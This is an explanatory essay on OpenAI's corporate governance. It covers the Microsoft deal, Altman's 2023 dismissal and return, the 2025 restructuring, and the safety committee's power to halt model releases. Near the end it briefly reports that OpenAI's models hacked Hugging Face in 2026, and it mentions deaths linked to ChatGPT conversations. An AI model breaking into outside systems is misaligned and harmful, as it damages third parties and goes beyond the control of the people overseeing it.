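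The public record of other payments between the two companies is patchy. Feldman and colleagues cite reports that Microsoft held a 49% stake and could take up to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recouped its investment. That share would have determined how fast Microsoft was paid, while the $92 billion target determined how much it could receive in total. The companies also shared revenue. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* cites a source who said Microsoft paid OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Neither company had confirmed the percentage that OpenAI paid Microsoft.

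Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could veto what an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed as "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed the approval of limited partners, who voted in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money.

The veto over mergers weakened one of OpenAI's safety promises. In March 2019, OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got little or nothing. By that summer, Microsoft, its largest investor, could apparently block such a merger. OpenAI's board could still have stopped work or helped a rival informally, but it could not have merged with the rival unless Microsoft agreed to the loss.

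One term worked against Microsoft. If OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose access to later models. This kept the most powerful systems out of the hands of a company with an ordinary duty to its shareholders. (Musk's lawyer told the court that the 2023 deal had extended Microsoft's access to AGI. GeekWire's account seems more likely, because in 2025 the companies negotiated over who could make the declaration, and they would have had little reason to if it no longer mattered.)

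The exclusion gave the board considerable leverage in principle, but it would have been hard to use because people can argue for years over whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. Declaring AGI would also have denied the system to Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's capital and computing. The restriction would have applied only to Microsoft, so OpenAI could still have released the same system itself.

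### Objections, and what the cap could do for safety

Some people objected to the change of form itself. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its plans for a commercial arm. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) mocked OpenAI for switching sectors and remarked that some of the directors meant to guard the mission could have money in the company. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the AI researcher Irpan (2020) recalled writing a post the day after the announcement and keeping it fairly private because "lots of people were yelling".

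OpenAI answered that donations would not pay for AGI, and that the cap would return most of the value to everyone if the company succeeded. Later events have supported the first claim. The cap was a serious attempt to address a real problem. If one company's machines could do most paid work, its owners might collect a large part of the world's income. In 2019, hardly any other company had offered to give up such a fortune in advance.

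The cap determined who would receive extreme wealth, but giving profits to a charity does not make a model safer, because a company with capped profits can skip a safety test as easily as any other company.

The cap could have affected safety indirectly by making investors less eager to gamble. Suppose an investor with $10 million in the company expects $900 million if OpenAI proceeds carefully. A reckless strategy offers a one-in-five chance of $10 billion and otherwise nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $2 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, the investor can receive at most $1 billion, so the gamble is worth only $200 million on average and the careful strategy is better for them.

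A profit cap discourages recklessness only when the possible returns are near the cap. If a careful strategy would earn an investor $20 million and a reckless one offered a one-in-five chance of $500 million, a $1 billion cap would not affect the decision. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it made its early choices about products and partners. Each yearly increase in the cap would also have moved it further away. Profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company, so the nonprofit stood to gain most from an extreme success, although its directors could not keep the money themselves.

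The cap also did not protect OpenAI from pressure to earn money quickly. At its launch, OpenAI LP planned to focus only on developing technology and hoped to work out how to make a return after it had created safe AGI. By February 2021, Altman was telling Microsoft that he wanted to earn it "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, the goal that people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a senior executive. She testified that Altman had told her they needed to reach it to keep Microsoft's investments coming. Investors with capped returns still want their money soon, and OpenAI needed a new round of funding every couple of years.

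The nonprofit board's control was the form's main protection against a dangerous release. Directors could hold a model back without fearing that investors would vote them out, and everyone with a stake had agreed in writing that such a decision might cost them money. But the board needed Microsoft's computing power and the staff's cooperation, and when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, it reversed the decision within days.

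## The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. No other nonprofit board has used its full legal power against the head of a leading AI company.

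Much of the detail came out only in 2025 and 2026, in sworn testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit. The jury did not decide whose account of the dismissal was true, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

### The complaint against Altman

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the three held equity in OpenAI.

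For at least a year, Sutskever had considered removing Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he told Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers that this became feasible only after several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors then asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

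The independent directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). McCauley said that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice's courtroom report (2026). Altman disputed this, telling the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

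Altman and the directors also disagreed about who should sit on the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. The board had only six seats, so one departure could have ended the majority held by Altman's critics.

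### From Friday to Tuesday

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat and was supposed to keep his job, but he resigned in protest.

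On Saturday the dismissal put a sale of employees' shares in doubt, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. OpenAI's staff had been about to sell some of their shares to a group of investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

By Sunday Murati had moved to rehire Altman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and said it stood by its decision. Microsoft then committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

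By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the whole board to resign, two new lead independent directors to take over, and Altman and Brockman to return. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. He told the court in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

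On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Altman and Taylor set out the terms in a message to staff on 29 November, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, alongside Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at that point, and Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. The share sale was soon set to go ahead again, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

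### What the board could do and what it could make happen

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. Investors had no vote over management and could not block the dismissal or elect new directors. Some looked for legal means to force the board to back down, and one person at a venture fund predicted a lawsuit within a day. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still three of the four remaining directors. They reversed the decision themselves, without a court or shareholder vote removing them.

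The board had no power over the people and companies that OpenAI needed to operate. To train a new model without Microsoft's computers, OpenAI would have had to find another supplier of similar scale, and the board had no time for that.

Microsoft had leverage without threatening to cut off any services, because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could offer OpenAI's researchers the same kind of work under Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company would still have had a stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said in interviews at the time that he would back Altman at either company. McCauley had the impression that Nadella wanted the old leadership restored, though he denied demanding it, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft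 OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

OpenAI's employees could leave whenever they liked. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, and Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who applied. The papers employees had signed about putting the mission before profit did not oblige them to stay. Customers were also free to leave, and some approached OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Cohere that Monday.

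Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. If staff had sold all of it, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though holdings were surely very uneven and some of the sellers may have been investors. Employees who owned shares had a strong financial reason to want Altman back quickly, though many employees may have backed him out of loyalty or anger at the board. The independent directors, who owned no shares, could offer employees nothing comparable for staying.

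Sutskever said that over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed this and said she had not arranged the call. The directors might not have been able to complete a merger, because Microsoft could apparently veto one.

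The directors could also have refused to give way and let the staff leave. Sutskever testified that when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied to the effect that destroying the company would be consistent with it. Her point makes sense for a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to keep a company alive, but it didn't fit the situation that weekend. If most of the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building similar models inside an ordinary corporation, and the nonprofit would have had no control over them.

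### Whether a better explanation would have worked

Nadella, who had no warning of the dismissal, called the board's conduct "amateur city". Microsoft's first concern was whether Altman had committed fraud or caused a security problem, but the directors never gave the company clear answers about the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar.

The directors failed to persuade even Murati, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. According to Bensinger and Babu (2026), she testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller explanation. Toner was less sympathetic, saying Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She said Murati would not serve as interim chief executive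 unless the board could legitimise its decision, and never told her own team how much her conversations with directors had influenced the board's decision.

The board had also prepared badly. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. In his memo, he had suggested people the directors might interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He had not checked several of the memo's claims himself, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

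The directors had understandable reasons for haste and secrecy. A longer inquiry would have given Altman time to win over a director or push one out, and a detailed public statement would probably have exposed Murati as a source. But their secrecy left them with no evidence they could show the staff on Friday afternoon.

A better-prepared board might well have divided the employees, especially if Murati had publicly defended the decision. The share sale and Microsoft's job offers would still have put pressure on the directors. The employees revolted so quickly and almost unanimously partly because the directors explained the dismissal poorly, but a well-explained dismissal might also have been reversed.

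### Whether safety was the cause

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and concluded that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board led to his removal. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances, although many people had at first assumed that the board acted over some dangerous advance in AI. It also found that the board's public statement was accurate, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

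OpenAI published only this summary, not the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. That is a reason for some caution, although Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The main finding also fits the accounts of people who had no reason to protect Altman. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati said her concerns were entirely about management.

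Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety, however. One part of Sutskever's memo dealt with GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that November, and an internal safety board, the DSB. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the DSB. Asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth, Murati answered "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review.

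Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, his nonprofit-law expert, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer was not testifying that this had happened. In his opinion, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. His reasoning explains how directors could dismiss a chief executive over candour and still be protecting safety. They had to rely on executives to tell them what the tests had found, and if they could not trust those reports, they could not sensibly decide whether to hold a model back.

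WilmerHale was therefore probably right that no particular product or discovery prompted the dismissal, but the dispute may still have involved safety. McCauley said the directors doubted they could oversee the for-profit company just as the stakes were about to get "a lot higher".

### What one case can show

The events of November 2023 showed that a board can have the power to dismiss a chief executive without controlling the company, contrary to a claim often made for nonprofit control. Stokel-Walker drew a similar lesson in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), writing that the mechanisms meant to oversee AI companies may be weaker than they appear.

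It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the nonprofit form. An ordinary board that suddenly dismissed a popular chief executive could have faced the same walkout, and Microsoft could have made the same offer. OpenAI's structure did shield the directors from an investor vote, as McCauley had hoped when she joined a board "structured to resist pressure from investors", but investors and staff had other ways to apply pressure.

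The board removed the chief executive rather than trying to stop a release. A three-month delay to a model, backed by an alarming test result, would have been much easier for employees to accept, and some might have supported it. Nobody knows how many of the 747 employees who had threatened to leave would have done so, because the directors gave way before anyone had to choose. The pending share sale made the timing unusually bad for the board, but fast-growing AI companies often have a share sale or funding round under way, and their researchers usually have other offers.

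In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried because the departing directors' replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a board committee on its mission. The hotline could help directors who suspect that executives are withholding information from them. None of these changes made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers or reduced what its employees would lose if the share price fell.

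## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its agreements with two attorneys general

On 27 December 2024, thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The for-profit company would become a Delaware PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, later compared this plan with what OpenAI actually did.

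Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's last valuation and 9% of the one it was then negotiating. The two attorneys general would have lost most of their power over the business, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled it. OpenAI had also not committed to naming its mission as the new company's public benefit.

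In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California that investors' demands were the main reason for the change. They said many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because the capped-profit company could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. OpenAI was also competing with Meta and Google, which planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI that year. OpenAI had still been able to raise money under the old structure, reaching a valuation of $157 billion, but it had promised its newest investors that it would change it.

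### The open letters and the May reversal

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of the planned conversion came out. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the value of the stake it was reportedly going to receive. OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the bid as a pretext for disrupting the company's fundraising. The bid may still have influenced the outcome. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to defend against a hostile takeover.

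Two public campaigns followed in April. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring and have the charity's assets valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. The other campaign, Not For Private Gain, argued in an open letter that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which it distinguished from building AGI. The group wrote that giving up control over how AGI was developed and governed would breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, because that control was so important to the nonprofit's purpose.

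On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the change as a response to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition. They accused the petitioners of opposing a restructuring that nobody was contemplating, but this was true only because OpenAI had just changed its plan. Their more substantial argument was that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the capped-profit company, and that it would exchange those for shares without diverting anything to private use. They cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit maker of the Firefox browser, as a precedent for a charity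 working through a business.

This answer did not address the directors' duties under the revised plan. The mission had outranked profit in the old company, but the lawyers said the new company's directors would owe the usual balancing duty. In a second letter that May, Not For Private Gain objected that the nonprofit's continued control would mean much less if the people running the business no longer had to put the mission first. The group said OpenAI could fix this by writing a stronger duty into the new company's charter, and the attorneys general eventually obtained such a clause for safety decisions.

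Negotiations continued until the autumn. In September the attorneys general wrote to the board about deaths linked to conversations with ChatGPT and said they would enforce OpenAI's safety obligations. On 28 October Jennings said in a statement that she did not object to the plan, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it. OpenAI completed the restructuring the same day.

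### What replaced the profit cap

The restructuring was a recapitalisation, in which the owners exchanged their existing interests for new ones. At closing, according to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

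The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares increases the further the price is above that level. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares this could be.

In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the investors' caps. The table compares this claim, including the nonprofit's own payment target, with a 26% stake. It assumes that the company pays out its entire value at once, and it starts from the 2023 targets, which totalled $275 billion and were due to rise by 20% a year. It leaves out the warrant, a further inflation adjustment and the terms of investors who joined after 2023.

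| Company's value | 26% stake | Old claim at the 2023 targets | Old claim after ten yearly increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $231 billion | At most $38 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |

At $500 billion, OpenAI's value when the deal closed, the old claim looks better than the new stake only if the payout comes soon. After two increases, the old claim would have fallen to about $113 billion. At $5 trillion, the old claim is worth far more, and the new stake overtakes it only after about fifteen increases. Press reports suggested that the warrant could add shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at that value, which would narrow the gap without closing it.

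A comparison at today's value also understates what the nonprofit gave up, because investors price a company at roughly the average of its possible future values. Suppose OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of being worth $5 trillion in ten years and would otherwise be worth nothing. Its average value would be $500 billion, and a 26% stake would be worth $130 billion on average. The nonprofit's old claim would be worth about $333 billion on average, because it paid most in the future where the company became valuable.

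The new stake has advantages. It gains value even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and the Foundation can sell shares to fund its work without waiting for investors to reach their targets. OpenAI's board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, and Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to examine them. Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of the old rights, but thought this unlikely. Nobody outside the negotiations can determine whether they do while the warrant's size and the later investors' caps are secret.

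The Foundation's share of the company can also shrink. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion.

### Class N stock and the choice of directors

The Foundation's control comes from OpenAI's Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. As Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

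In a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI made commitments in return. Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments as conditions of its Statement of No Objection. Under the second clause of the California memorandum, only the Foundation's board may appoint directors of OpenAI Group.

The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can other shareholders. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets holders of two-thirds of the shares dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its 26%, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. That would be difficult to achieve, but the required percentage falls as the Foundation's stake shrinks, and if the Foundation sold all its shares,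 the remaining shareholders could remove a few safety-minded directors every year. The Foundation could then appoint similar replacements, so investors could more easily use this power to harass the board than to take control of it.

The seventh clause adds a set of vetoes. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's governance guidelines;
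- change the mission in its charter;
- agree to a change of control or sell a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These vetoes protect against the business dismantling the structure that controls it. The Foundation cannot use them to block a product, a military contract or a lobbying campaign. Its board may also give up the Class N stock.

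### Mission alone on safety

The most important concession is in the eighth clause. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. This goes much further than a PBC's ordinary balancing duty. For example, if tests on a new model are ambiguous, directors may not treat the imminent loss of customers to a rival as a reason to release it. On other matters, such as prices or acquisitions, directors balance the three interests as usual.

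OpenAI also agreed that its company would have the same mission as the nonprofit and would publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles for carrying out that mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the company's certificate of incorporation does not include the Charter's promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain argued that the promise would legally bind the company only if the certificate included it.

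The mission-only rule is also less strict than it appears. OpenAI's lawyers reminded California that the Charter calls for OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge of AI. A director considering only the mission could vote for a risky release on the grounds that falling behind would leave AGI to less responsible companies, and this would be the same decision that a director who cared only about revenue would make.

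### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation, so its members act for the Foundation in their committee work. Under the ninth clause, OpenAI Group and the Foundation had to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The eleventh clause confirms that the SSC can require protective measures, up to and including stopping a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

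The SSC's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post when the restructuring closed. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, along with any other information they get about safety and security. This gives the SSC better access to information than the nonprofit's board had in November 2022, when that board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

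At least one other director had to switch to serving only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Two such directors would still be a small minority of that board. They are probably useful because their only legal duty is to the mission and they can speak up or contact the attorneys general.

OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC can therefore get access to engineers and its own experts if the Foundation's directors choose to use this arrangement.

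### Notice, meetings and remedies

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta's office may hire experts to review such a proposal and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days. Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

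OpenAI does not have to notify either attorney general before releasing a model. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI Group also has to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware's statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The meetings could reveal a pattern of poor decisions, but a model may have been on the market for months before anyone discusses it at one.

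The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears any disputes. The memorandum sets no fines or automatic penalties, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge for a suitable order. Bonta promised not to object only if what OpenAI had told him was accurate and the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, and he reserved all his other rights.

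If OpenAI released a model that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had ordered it to hold back, the breach would be obvious and a court could act on it. It would be much harder to prove that the SSC had allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The attorneys general could bring that case, because they can enforce the duties of nonprofit directors, but they would have to show why a committee of experts had decided as it did.

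As a stockholder, the Foundation could also sue OpenAI Group's directors over the balancing duty, since it owns far more than the 2% that Delaware law requires for such a suit. Its board would then be suing a board made up of nearly the same people.

### How a model gets released

The attorneys general secured a power to intervene in releases, but OpenAI's executives make the initial decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, covers models that might plausibly cause severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. It works as follows:

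1. Staff run automated tests and compile a report on the model's capabilities.
2. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level. High means that it would significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical that it could introduce an unprecedented one.
3. If it has, staff report on the safeguards, and the panel judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
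4. The panel recommends release, further testing, or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.
6. The SSC can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without it. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without them. It must then announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

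The SSC is therefore the first body in this process that does not answer to the chief executive. Under the framework it can review a decision, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. But the "effective approval right" in the 2025 agreements suggests that OpenAI needs the committee's consent first. The contract between the Foundation and the company and the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the SSC's powers would resolve this, but both are private.

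Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit supports the stronger reading. He said that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data before a "final review" had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. A committee with real power to delay models is a considerable improvement on a board whose only well-known intervention was to dismiss the chief executive. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever held back a model that the company badly wanted to release.

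OpenAI wrote this version of the framework before the restructuring, and it does not reflect the split between the Foundation and the company. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity.

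### Objections and answers

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's earlier *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023, and urged the two officials to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit. Kolter's later testimony about delays is some evidence against Weissman's claim, though he was describing the SSC's work rather than the wider board's.

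The charge is persuasive largely because the boards overlap. At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also served on OpenAI Group's board. When the Foundation considers whether to replace the company's directors, nearly everyone voting is therefore judging their own performance. Not For Private Gain warned that if these people were loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. That power would mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

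OpenAI said it kept the boards together to avoid "fragmented governance". This concern has some merit, since a separate board might know too little about the company to oversee it, as happened before Altman's dismissal. The attorneys general required the shared directors to take annual training in their two sets of duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. The training may help directors notice conflicts between those duties, but it will do little to stop a director who knowingly favors the company.

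A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent. Its board decides who qualifies, but employees and managers cannot. OpenAI counts Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo as independent, although Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models and D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. These ties don't show that either would favour profit over safety, but a stricter definition of independence would have kept the question from arising.

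Critics also object that the agreements do not define "safety and security". The term clearly covers whether to release a model that could help build a weapon. It is unclear whether it covers a chatbot's emotional effect on teenagers, a contract with the armed forces or a decision to reduce monitoring to save computing power. Directors must ignore shareholders' interests only on issues that the term covers, and OpenAI will usually be the first to decide which issues those are. Not For Private Gain criticised the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company might protect its profits by opposing safety laws. The vague wording could also help the public, since an attorney general could argue in court for a broad meaning.

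The SSC's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain argued that they could not do this effectively without full-time staff and outside experts. The attorneys general secured a right to such resources but did not specify a budget or a minimum number of staff.

The group also worried that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, because the warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold. This concern is fair, although the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps had a similar flaw.

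The restructuring removed one protection entirely. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, so it was possible that nobody would sell it. Under the new terms, Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the Foundation has no special authority over it beyond its powers over directors and safety decisions. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", since OpenAI had set up its business in 2019 to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern.

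The group concluded that the outcome was a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit kept the choice of directors and a veto over safety decisions, which was an improvement on the first plan. But it lost management of the business, the general priority of mission over profit, and its claim to the largest profits, all of which it had before the restructuring. The group thought OpenAI had to justify the change against that earlier structure. Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring, which did not require them to endorse it as the best way to serve the charity's purpose.

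Not For Private Gain suggested judging the new structure by what happened over the following year. It proposed watching how directors handled their two roles, whether OpenAI appointed an independent chief executive for the nonprofit and a Foundation director with relevant expertise, whether the SSC received staff, and how much OpenAI told the public.

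## OpenAI's first year under the agreements

Not For Private Gain proposed judging the 2025 agreements by what OpenAI did over the following year. Outsiders can easily check some of this, such as who sits on which board, but it is much harder to tell whether the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) changed any decision executives would otherwise have made.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, graded the company after a year. Its *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. This seems a fair judgement of the boards, though some of the coalition's other criticisms go further than the documents support.

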